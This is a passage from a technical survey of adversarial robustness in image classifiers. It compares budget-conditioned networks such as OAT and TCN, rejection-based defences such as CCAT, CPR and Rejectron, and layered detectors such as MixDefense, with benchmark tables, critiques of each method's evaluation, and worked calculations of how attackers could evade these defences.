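| Fashion-MNIST: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Blind | 88.8 | 79.4 | 42.3 | 5.8 |
| | PGD at 0.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10: 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | Blind | 85.8 | 83.4 | 73.8 | 46.8 |
| | PGD at 0.024 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 46.6 |
| | None | 92.0 | 76.4 | 58.7 | 39.5 |

On MNIST, the specialist is better in every column, including clean accuracy, and the accuracy of blind training also drops sharply between 0.2 and 0.3. Xie and colleagues point out that their method is at a disadvantage here because it measures length in the L2 norm. Against DeepFool's L2 attacks, it beat the specialist on Fashion-MNIST, where the average height of its budget curve was 73.9%, against 69.3% for the specialist, but it still trailed on MNIST, with 84.8% against 92.2%.

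The CIFAR-10 rows, which look better for blind training, deserve little trust. The undefended network keeps 39.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, whereas the undefended network in the matrix of specialists had zero accuracy at 8/255, which is only slightly larger. Xie and colleagues trained all their networks on softened labels, which can make PGD fail without making a network robust.

### Drawing the budget at random

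A simpler method draws a new ε at random during training. Hou and Liu used this uniform-epsilon training as one baseline for their own network. Their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 87.59% on clean images, 67.01% at 4/255 and 39.21% at 8/255. It averaged 71.23% over the five budgets from 0 to 8/255.

These results are close to those of a specialist trained only at 4/255, which averaged 70.62%. The uniform network was about one point worse on clean images and 2.6 points better at 8/255. Because the same weights are used at every budget, training with random budgets leads to a compromise, much as training at a single intermediate budget does.

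The compromise is weakest at the top of the range, because large budgets make up only part of the training. In another experiment, Hou and Liu used budgets from 0 to 0.3, on a scale they do not define. At 0.3, the uniform network was 3.6% accurate, compared with 12.2% for a specialist trained at 0.3. The uniform network was more accurate than the specialist only at budgets up to 0.1. A defender who draws training budgets from a range should therefore not expect protection across all of it, and might extend the range beyond the largest attack expected.

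### Networks with an adjustable robustness setting

A network can avoid the single compromise if someone can change its behaviour after training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built a classifier with a second input, λ, that controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The training loss for an image is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

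In ordinary adversarial training, λ is fixed. Here the trainer draws λ for each image from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and gives it to the network along with the image. Small side networks convert λ into a multiplier and an offset for each channel, which is one of the many maps a layer produces, each marking where some pattern appears in the image. After training, the user can pick any λ from 0 to 1.

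The first version hardly responded to λ. On SVHN, robust accuracy stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% for every λ from 0.1 to 1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel using averages collected in training. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so the team kept two sets, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. Changing λ could then move the same network from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy.

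The method is a budget-specific defence because the attack budget stays at 8/255 in training and testing for every value of λ. Changing λ adjusts how much clean accuracy the network gives up for robustness at that budget, but no value prepares it for a larger attack.

In *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) compared this method (OAT) with two successors on CIFAR-10. FLOAT adds random noise to the network's weights when the user expects attacks. Their own method, SMART, also does this and uses a different half of the later layers' weights for each setting. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in percent.

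| Method | Set for clean images | Set for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PGD-trained networks | 94.8 / 0.8 | 87.4 / 55.7 |
| OAT | 92.8 / 21.7 | 88.2 / 53.7 |
| FLOAT | 95.2 / 22.0 | 89.0 / 56.3 |
| SMART | 95.3 / 19.4 | 89.0 / 57.8 |

Each adjustable network roughly matches the separate networks it replaces. The table also shows that setting OAT for clean images instead of attacks loses 32 points under attack, while the reverse mistake loses fewer than 5 points on clean images. The small leads of FLOAT and SMART under attack are less certain, since random weights can make PGD less effective and Kundu and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results.

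SMART's results also suggest that the two settings benefit from shared features. When the settings shared no weights in the later layers, SMART scored 84.6% on clean images and 51.6% under attack with the attack setting. Letting them share some of those weights raised the scores to 89.0% and 57.8%.

### The Threat Conditional Network

Hou and Liu use the perturbation budget itself as the extra input. Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) has one shared image network and a small adaptor that modifies it for a given ε. They expect this to work because networks trained separately at different budgets seem to arrange the classes in much the same way, which would make five separate networks largely redundant.

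A single small number such as 4/255 gives the adaptor little to work with, so TCN first converts it into a longer list, called a Fourier embedding:

$$\Phi(\epsilon) = \big[\sin(2\pi\omega\epsilon),\; \cos(2\pi\omega\epsilon)\big]$$

Here ω is a list of frequencies drawn at random, and each contributes one sine and one cosine. High frequencies make small differences between budgets easier to detect. For a frequency of 10, a budget of 0 becomes the pair (0, 1), 4/255 becomes (0.83, 0.55) and 8/255 becomes (0.92, −0.39). For a frequency of 1, the three pairs are nearly the same, so low frequencies keep similar budgets close together.

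The adaptor turns this list into two numbers for each channel, a scaling term Γ and a shift B, and changes the channel's values h to

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\,h + B(\epsilon)$$

If h is 2, Γ is 0.03 and B is −0.1, the new value is 1.96. OAT adjusts channels in the same way, with λ in place of ε. The adaptor increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, from 11.17 million to 11.69 million, and the computation for each image by less than 0.1%.

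Training minimises the following objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\,\epsilon),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The trainer draws the budget ε from a distribution P and uses it both to limit the attack and as an input to the network. Uniform-epsilon training uses it only to limit the attack. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, P gives a probability of 3/7 to clean images and 1/7 each to budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A larger share of clean images raises clean accuracy, which was 93.9% with this distribution and 92.1% with equal shares for all five budgets, including zero.

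The trained adaptor changes the scaling surprisingly little. Hou and Liu report one scaling value per layer, and the largest change between the settings of 0 and 8/255 is from 1.025 to 0.989. They suggest that the lower values at large budgets suppress features that attacks can easily disturb. Individual channels may change more than these per-layer values, and the shifts also contribute to the adaptor's effect.

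### Comparison with uniform training and groups of specialists

The next table shows Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under 20 rounds of PGD, in percent. "Best specialist" is the highest score in each column among the five specialists. "Ensemble" combines five networks, and MoRE is a mixture of experts, in which an extra component sets the weight given to each of several networks.

| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
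|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 74.0 |
| TCN, set to the attack's budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |
| Uniform-epsilon training | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 | 71.2 |
| MoRE | 84.5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 63.1 | 41.2 | 67.8 |
| Ensemble | 94.5 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 49.9 | 20.1 | 65.1 |

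In the second row, TCN receives the exact budget of each attack, which a defender would not normally know. The third row does not use this information, so it is the fairer comparison with uniform-epsilon training. TCN leads there by almost two points on average, mostly because it does better against attacks of 8/255. The two networks are practically equal on clean images.

Knowing the exact budget adds only 1.5 points to TCN's average, and most of the benefit comes from knowing that an image is clean or almost clean. TCN gains 6.4 points on clean images and 3.7 at 1/255, but loses 3.4 at 4/255, where it does better with the wrong setting of 8/255 than with the correct one. Similarly, training specialists above the attack's budget improved their accuracy.

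MoRE and the ensemble each have 55.87 million parameters, five times as many as one ResNet-18, but their average accuracy is below the 69.8% of the specialist trained at 8/255. The ensemble behaves much like the 1/255 specialist, with only 20% accuracy at 8/255. If it averages its members' outputs, the networks trained on small attacks may dominate the average because they tend to be more confident, even when they are wrong. An attacker can then target those networks.

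Hou and Liu conclude that TCN beats these larger systems, but only TCN was told the budget. A defender who had five specialists and also knew the budget would use the one trained for it and get an average accuracy of about 74%, less than one point below TCN. TCN's much larger advantage is that it needs about a fifth of the parameters and one training run instead of five.

### Results under AutoAttack and on harder datasets

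TCN's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks or disappears when AutoAttack replaces PGD. The table, again in percent, compares TCN with the two specialists trained at the largest budgets.

| Network | Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TCN, set to the attack's budget | 93.9 | 84.3 | 73.9 | 54.7 | 25.3 | 66.4 |
| | 4/255 specialist | 88.5 | 80.6 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 26.8 | 65.2 |
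| | 8/255 specialist | 84.1 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 57.0 | 31.3 | 63.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TCN, set to the attack's budget | 94.6 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 52.8 | 24.5 | 66.8 |
| | 4/255 specialist | 90.9 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 63.1 | 31.5 | 69.9 |
| | 8/255 specialist | 86.4 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 37.5 | 68.2 |

With the wide network, both specialists have a higher average than TCN, although neither receives any information about the attack. Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or surpasses the best specialist at every budget under all three of their attacks. Their AutoAttack results contradict this at budgets of 2/255 and above on both networks.

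Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers TCN's robust accuracy more than that of the specialists. At 8/255 on ResNet-18, TCN loses 20 points and the 8/255 specialist loses 12. On the wide network, they lose 22 and 8 points. PGD therefore misses many of TCN's adversarial examples, and part of TCN's robustness in the earlier table comes from a weak test. The robustness of TCN fixed at 8/255 may also be overstated, because Hou and Liu give only PGD results for it.

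The specialists in this study may also be weaker than they could be. The ResNet-18 that Sridhar and colleagues trained at 8/255 kept 48.8% accuracy under 20 rounds of PGD at that budget, compared with 43.1% for Hou and Liu's specialist and 45.2% for TCN. TCN's small lead at 8/255 could disappear against a better-trained specialist.

On Tiny-ImageNet, TCN performs poorly even under PGD. With the wide network, it scores 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the matching specialist, and averages 49.4% over the five budgets, compared with 51.9% for the 4/255 specialist. With ResNet-18, TCN's average is closer to the 4/255 specialist's, at 45.7% to 46.2%. One possible cause is that at most a fifth of the training draws in Hou and Liu's scheme are at 8/255, which may be too few for a harder task with 200 classes.

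The CIFAR-100 results are more favourable to TCN, which averages 46.6% with ResNet-18 and 50.0% with the wide network, about four and two points more than the respective 4/255 specialists. But the ResNet-18 average includes a puzzling 38.9% at 4/255. When Hou and Liu varied the share of clean images in training, all four versions of that network scored between 34.2% and 34.5% at 4/255, so none reproduced the main result. TCN would still be ahead on average with these lower figures.

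Hou and Liu also claim that TCN generalises to unseen budgets. They tested attacks of 3/255, 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, which all lie between its training budgets, and set TCN to the next training budget above each attack. At 6/255, for example, TCN was set to 8/255 and scored 57.6%, against 54.5% for the 8/255 specialist. This is useful evidence that a defender can round the budget up. The experiment did not test whether the Fourier embedding works for new values of ε, because the network never received one. It also did not include any attacks above TCN's largest training budget of 8/255.

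### Setting the budget at test time

TCN needs a value of ε for every input. Hou and Liu leave unknown budgets to future work, suggesting Bayesian inference or attack detection. The simplest policy is to fix ε at the largest budget in the range. The defender then has an ordinary classifier with no budget estimate for an attacker to manipulate, but its clean accuracy is 6.4 points lower than at the lowest setting.

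The setting could also depend on information from outside the image. Wang and colleagues describe a self-driving system that favours robustness when it enters an unfamiliar environment. An identity-checking service could use a high setting for new accounts and a lower one for established customers. An attacker cannot change such a setting by altering the image, but one who knows the policy may look for situations where the setting is low.

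Estimating ε from the image is riskier. The budget limits the difference from an original that the defender does not have, so an estimator must rely on indirect signs such as unusual fine detail. Write e(x) for its estimate. An attacker who knows the system includes the estimator in the attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\;e(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

The estimate gives the attacker a second way to cause an error. The same change that pushes the image towards a wrong class can also lower the estimate, so that the network uses a less robust setting. A statistical detector has the same weakness.

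Hou and Liu measured how much a wrong setting lowers accuracy. With TCN set to 0, accuracy under an attack of 8/255 falls to 11.68%, compared with 45.16% at the correct setting. An attacker who can always force an estimate of 0 could therefore reduce TCN's accuracy to about 12%, far below the 39% of uniform-epsilon training. Forcing the estimate up does less harm, since the highest setting lowers accuracy by 6.4 points on clean images and by 3.7 points at 1/255. It is therefore safer for the estimator to default to a high setting unless there is strong evidence that the image is clean.

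Whether the estimator is worth having depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share a of the inputs carries attacks of 8/255, the estimator recognises every clean image, and attackers fool it in a share q of their attempts. Compared with a fixed setting of 8/255, the estimator changes overall accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$6.4\,(1-a) - 33.5\,a\,q$$

Even if attackers always fool it, the estimator raises overall accuracy as long as they attack fewer than 16% of inputs. If they fool it half the time, the threshold is about 28%. These thresholds rely on PGD results, which overstate TCN's robustness.

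Overall accuracy is a reasonable measure for a photo-sorting service, where one more mislabelled picture matters little, but not for a face-recognition check or a malware filter, where an attacker may need only one success. With q = 1, an attacker using a budget of 8/255 succeeds on 88% of images instead of 55%, however rare attacks are. The defender of such a system would do better to fix the setting at the top of the range and accept the loss of clean accuracy.

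## Hybrid systems that classify small changes and reject or repair large ones

The hybrids in this section label inputs with small changes and reject or repair those with large ones, whereas the hybrid networks in the previous section label every input, however large the change.

### Confidence that falls with distance

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label. Adversarial training trains a network to be confident in the correct label everywhere within the training budget, but the network can be confidently wrong just beyond it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead trained networks to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a defender can reject inputs that receive low confidence.

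In their method, CCAT, half of each training batch is clean and half is attacked. The training attack looks for the change within ε that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The network then learns to output the following probabilities for the attacked image:

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

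e<sub>y</sub> is the distribution that puts all the probability on the true class, K is the number of classes, and ρ controls how quickly confidence falls. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which gives the following targets for ten classes.

| Size of change, as a share of ε | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 64% | 4% |
| 10% | 41% | 7% |
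| 20% | 20% | 9% |
| 50% or more | 10% | 10% |

Training includes no perturbations larger than ε. Stutz and colleagues expect the network to keep giving all classes similar probabilities beyond that limit, since nothing leads it to favour any class far from the training images. They set the rejection threshold on held-out images so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

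Each network was tested with seven attacks, and the most confident wrong answer was kept for each image. The table gives the error rate among images that have at least one version within the budget that passes the threshold. The adversarially trained networks were trained on the same mix of clean and attacked images and could also reject inputs. The smaller attack in each pair matches the training budget.

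| Dataset | Attack size | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100.0 | 11.9 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |

On MNIST, CCAT seemed to remove the sharp drop in accuracy just above the training budget. On CIFAR-10, it gave almost no protection against L-infinity attacks at twice the training budget, but it reduced errors under L2 attacks of length 2 from 98.4% to 52.2% and made fewer errors on clean images.

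On SVHN, the best single run of any attack caused 23.6% errors on CCAT, but combining all 84 runs raised this to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT is harder to attack. But the runs against CCAT succeeded on such different images that each probably missed many adversarial examples, and a better search might find more.

### A stronger attack on CCAT

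Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found such a search in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). They trained CCAT networks with the original setup and ran PGD towards each wrong class in turn, using several step sizes. The table compares this attack with backtracking PGD, one of the original seven attacks, which undoes any step that doesn't help. An image counts as safe if the network labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every attacked version.

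| Dataset | Attack size | Safe under the original PGD | Safe under the stronger PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Under the stronger attack by Chen and colleagues, CCAT's protection above the training budget mostly held on MNIST but nearly vanished on SVHN. Each run of this attack took 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the original, but Chen and colleagues repeated the runs for every wrong class and step size. The stronger attack therefore used at least 27,000 steps per image, against about 10,000 for the original, so some of its greater success may come from extra computation and not only from better targets and step sizes.

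Chen and colleagues also found that CCAT rejects images after very small changes. With an attack budget of 0.4 on MNIST, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make CCAT reject 99.3% of test images. The training targets encourage this, since a change of a tenth of ε lowers the target for the true class to 41%.

### Stratified rejection

Most tests of detectors count rejecting an altered input as a success, whatever the size of the change. Chen and colleagues object that rejection often has drawbacks. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in. They propose stratified rejection, in which the penalty for rejecting an input falls, or at least does not rise, as the change gets larger.

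Write r for the size of the change and ℓ(r) for the cost of rejection, between 0 and 1. A wrong label costs 1 and a correct label costs nothing. For each image, the attacker picks the change within ε that costs the defender most, and the average of these costs is the total robust loss:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \text{cost}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \text{cost}(x+\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & f(x+\delta)=y\\ \ell(\|\delta\|) & f \text{ rejects } x+\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

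One choice of ℓ is the ramp (1 − r/ε)<sup>t</sup>. With t = 2 and a budget ε of 8/255, the loss for rejecting an image is 0.56 after a change of 2/255 and 0.06 after a change of 6/255. Another choice is a step function, which assigns the full loss up to a chosen size of change and zero beyond it.

A defender who doesn't know in advance how heavily to penalise rejections can plot a robustness curve. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change of size up to αε and either labels correctly or rejects under every larger change up to ε. At α = 0, the classifier can reject any altered image without penalty. At α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, so the curve gives ordinary robust accuracy.

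### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues' defence starts with an ordinary classifier and rejects any input within a distance s of its decision boundary. Suppose an image lies 7/255 from the boundary and s is 2/255. A change slightly larger than 7/255 can fool the classifier alone. With the rejection rule, the image keeps its correct label under changes of less than 5/255, and an attacker needs more than 9/255 to get a wrong label accepted. With a change between those sizes, the attacker can at most force a rejection. The system also rejects unaltered images that lie within 2/255 of the boundary.

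For two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that the error at a given α is no higher than the original classifier's error at a budget of

$$\epsilon' = \max(\alpha\epsilon + s,\; \epsilon - s)$$

With ε = 8/255, s = 2/255 and α = 1/4, the new budget is 6/255. With α = 1, it is 10/255, so the guarantee is worse than without rejection. The paper also shows that no other rule can improve this bound for all data distributions.

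Nobody can compute the exact distance to a neural network's decision boundary, so Chen and colleagues' system, CPR, runs PGD within distance s of the input image and rejects the image if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, it runs ten rounds of PGD with s = 0.0055, about 1.4/255. They chose s so that CPR rejects about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for small 20-layer networks trained at 8/255, where rejecting an altered image counts as a success.

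| Defence | Clean images rejected | Safe at 8/255 | Safe at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| PGD training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| PGD training, CPR | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

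CPR adds 6 to 9 points, close to the gain expected from the geometry. In the experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, the 8/255 specialist lost 4 to 5 points for each 1/255 added to the attack, so moving the point of failure out by 1.4/255 should add 6 or 7 points. The gain is useful, but an attacker with a budget of 16/255 still defeats CPR on almost four in five images.

CPR also does well when rejection carries a moderate penalty. With the ramp penalty above, the total robust loss at 8/255 is 0.44 for TRADES with CPR, 0.50 for TRADES with a confidence threshold and 0.98 for CCAT. But if every rejection counts as an error, TRADES with CPR is at most 45.9% accurate at 8/255, while TRADES alone is 48.7% accurate.

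This trade-off is much larger on MNIST, where Chen and colleagues set s to 0.1. A PGD-trained network without rejection is never correct under attacks of 0.4, whereas the same network with CPR is safe on 90.4% of images. But an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can force a rejection or an error on at least 87.7% of images, compared with errors on 15.3% without CPR. CPR therefore makes it harder to get a forged digit accepted but easier to stop the service from working.

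Chen and colleagues attacked the complete system. Their strongest attack searches for a wrong label that passes the PGD check, and uses BPDA to compute gradients as if the check returned its input unchanged. For TRADES with CPR, 61.5% of images were safe under standard AutoAttack and 57.2% under the adaptive attack. The approximation is reasonable on CIFAR-10, where the check moves each value by at most 1.4/255. It is less accurate on MNIST, where the check can move values by 0.1, so the 90.4% figure is less certain.

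### How much rejection can gain

Rejection might seem to make robustness much easier, since the system only has to notice an attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that it can at most double the budget, if computing time is ignored. Given any system that is safe at ε with rejection, he builds a classifier that needs no rejection and is equally robust at ε/2:

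1. Run the system on the input. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that the system accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, and the system is safe on the original. The original lies within the search area and the system accepts it, so the search will find at least one accepted image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the system never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the new classifier is correct. The search may take impractically long for a neural network, but it needs no additional training data.

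Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a system that is safe at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of its decision boundary. Chen and colleagues use this rule, with s = ε/2. But the system also rejects every clean image that close to the boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the original classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

Tramèr uses the reduction to check whether published claims are plausible. He examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known had 30%. He attributes most of the inflated claims to tests that used only fixed attacks not adapted to the detector.

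CPR passes this check. Its 57.1% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, about what the specialists of Hou and Liu achieved under AutoAttack. The check can expose implausible claims, but passing it doesn't confirm a result. The first CCAT results on CIFAR-10 also pass, since 38.2% at 16/255 implies only 38.2% at 8/255, yet the stronger attack cut the reported 38.2% to 8.8%.

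The reduction also implies that the TRADES network, which is 48.7% accurate at 8/255, could in principle be 48.7% safe at 16/255 with rejection, more than twice CPR's result. However, it would need s = 8/255 and would reject or mislabel about half of all clean images. Certified defences come close to the predicted doubling of attack size at equal accuracy. Tramèr compares a certified classifier that keeps 39% accuracy at 4/255 with a certified detector that keeps 37% at 8/255.

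The proof relies on the triangle inequality, so the size of an attack must be a true distance. The number of pixels in a sticker, counted as one contiguous patch, is not a true distance, so the reduction does not limit detectors of stickers in the same way.

### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a guarantee with no budget at all. An attacker may replace test inputs with anything, provided that some classifier in a known family gives the correct label to every input. Their algorithm, Rejectron, handles two-class problems and waits for a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject:

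1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

Suppose the family of classifiers consists of thresholds on a line. The training examples are negative up to 3 and positive from 5, and the trained threshold is 4. Someone then submits hundreds of inputs at 4.5, which the classifier labels positive. A threshold of 4.9 fits the training data equally well but labels them negative, so Rejectron rejects them. It accepts an input at 6 because every threshold that fits the data labels it positive.

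With n training examples and n test inputs, two quantities are each at most b with probability 1 − η: the share of test inputs that Rejectron accepts and mislabels, and the share that it rejects although nobody altered them. The bound is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\eta}$$

where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and 99% probability, b is 5.4%. The attacker can know everything about the algorithm and the training data.

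For a family with d = 10, the bound rises to 17%. If the VC dimension of a ResNet-18 were roughly equal to its 11 million parameters, a bound of 5% would require about 350 billion training images. A faster algorithm would not remove this problem, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, no method can make errors and wrong rejections shrink faster than the square root of d/n.

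Rejectron may also reject every input the attacker has altered, even slightly. If the attacker alters 30% of a batch, Rejectron can reject up to 30% plus b of it. So it could supply the rejecting part of a hybrid, but the classifier would still have to label slightly altered inputs correctly.

Rejectron has one advantage over CCAT and CPR because it processes inputs as a batch. When a system classifies each input separately, an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and misclassifies can submit that input a thousand times. Rejectron can detect the cluster of copies. Because it needs a batch, it suits an image-sharing site that reviews uploads every night better than a car that must react at once.

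### Repairing the input at test time

A system can also try to repair an input before classifying it. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) adds a layer in front of an already trained classifier f, which needs no retraining. The layer finds the label ŷ(x) that f currently predicts, then changes the input to make f more confident in that label:

$$g(x) = f(x+\gamma), \qquad \gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(x+\zeta),\,\hat y(x)\big)$$

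When the classifier f labels a clean image correctly, the layer moves the image away from the decision boundary. But if an attack has already changed the prediction, the layer strengthens the wrong answer. Suppose f labels an attacked image of a dog "cat" with 70% confidence. The layer might raise the confidence to 95%, and the final label is still "cat".

This limits how much the layer can protect against a white-box attacker. A label with more than half the probability remains the most likely label if its probability rises, so any adversarial example that fools f with more than 50% confidence also fools the protected system. The attacker can therefore ignore the layer and attack f directly. If an attack computed through the layer succeeds much less often than an attack on f alone, the attack through the layer is probably missing examples that the direct attack would find. The layer may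 still help against black-box attackers, who have to learn from the scores the system returns.

A system that uses class-conditioned transformation moves the input towards each class in turn and chooses the class that needs the shortest move. It doesn't rely on the classifier's first prediction, so it can correct a wrong label. If an attacked image of a dog needs a change of length 1.2 to become a convincing dog and 2.0 to become a convincing cat, the system labels it "dog", even if the classifier first predicted "cat". An attacker who knows the rule would try to shorten the move to the wrong class, so a fair test has to include attacks on these lengths as well as on the classifier.

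### Separate layers for large and small changes

*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) combines two detectors, one for large changes and one for small ones. Before classification, the first detector measures colour noise. At each pixel, it subtracts the average of the red, green and blue values from each of the three, then combines the differences into one number. A filter brings out abrupt variation between neighbouring pixels. The filtered values cluster near zero in clean images and spread out in heavily attacked ones, so the detector rejects an image when the spread is too large.

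The second detector, ContraNet, works after classification. A generative network creates a new image from the input and the predicted label. If the classifier has labelled a slightly altered picture of a dog "cat", the new image should look different from the input. Another network measures the difference, and the system rejects the input if the difference is too large.

Yang, Gao and colleagues argue that both detectors resist adaptive attacks because an attacker cannot compute gradients through them. They also report case studies in which the system withstood such attacks. The argument is weak, since attackers can often approximate the missing gradients with BPDA. Moreover, ContraNet consists of neural networks, so an attacker who chooses the wrong label in advance should be able to compute gradients through most of it.

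An attacker can also evade the first detector, which is intended for large changes, without using gradients. The detector measures how each of a pixel's colour values differs from their average, so brightening or darkening the pixel doesn't affect the measurement. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average of 0.4 and differences of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Adding 0.2 to all three values raises the average to 0.6 but leaves the differences the same. The change can be any size, unless values reach the end of the range. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can still choose 1,024 values freely, one per pixel instead of the usual three. ContraNet might still detect the altered image.

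A convincing test has to attack all the parts together, because the attacker needs one image that the classifier mislabels, the noise detector accepts and ContraNet accepts as consistent with the wrong label. Separate tests of the detectors can't show how often such an image exists.

### Calculating the success rate against a layered defence

Suppose a defender takes the CIFAR-10 network that kept 53%, 18% and 1% accuracy at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and adds a hypothetical detector that works better on larger changes. An attack then succeeds only if the network misclassifies the input and the detector misses it.

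| Attack size | Attacks that beat the network | Share of these the detector stops | Attacks that beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47% | 10% | 42% |
| 16/255 | 82% | 50% | 41% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The average success rate over the three sizes is 28%, but this average is useful only if attackers choose sizes at random. An attacker allowed 32/255 can make a change of 8/255 and succeed 42% of the time. Improving the detector at 32/255 would not lower that rate. Doubling its detection rate at 8/255 to 20% would reduce success at that size to 38%, but the attacker would then switch to 16/255 and succeed 41% of the time.

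The attack may also succeed most often at a perturbation size between those tested. If the network's accuracy and the detector's success rate both change linearly between 8/255 and 16/255, then at 12/255 the network would misclassify 64.5% of attacked images and the detector would stop 30% of these attacks. The attacker would succeed on 45% of images, more than at any size in the table.

An attacker who can try several perturbation sizes on each image does better. The network fails on 47% of images at 8/255, on another 35% by 16/255 and on another 17% by 32/255. If the detector's decisions at different sizes are independent, the attacker succeeds on 95% of the first group, 50.5% of the second and 1% of the third, or about 63% of all images. In practice, the decisions would probably be correlated, which would lower this figure.

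Even this defence may be unrealistic. It would be safe on about 37% of images at 32/255, which by Tramèr's reduction implies a classifier with 37% accuracy at 16/255. The network here has 18% accuracy at that size, and the version that Shaeiri and colleagues trained further, up to 16/255, had 32%. A detector with these success rates is much harder to build against attackers who know about it than against attackers who ignore it.

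The detector will also reject some clean images. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of them, and each wrong rejection costs c times as much as a wrong label. Rejecting attacked images costs nothing. If a share a of inputs is attacked and the detector lowers the attacker's success rate by B percentage points, it is worth having when

$$B\,a > 5c\,(1-a)$$

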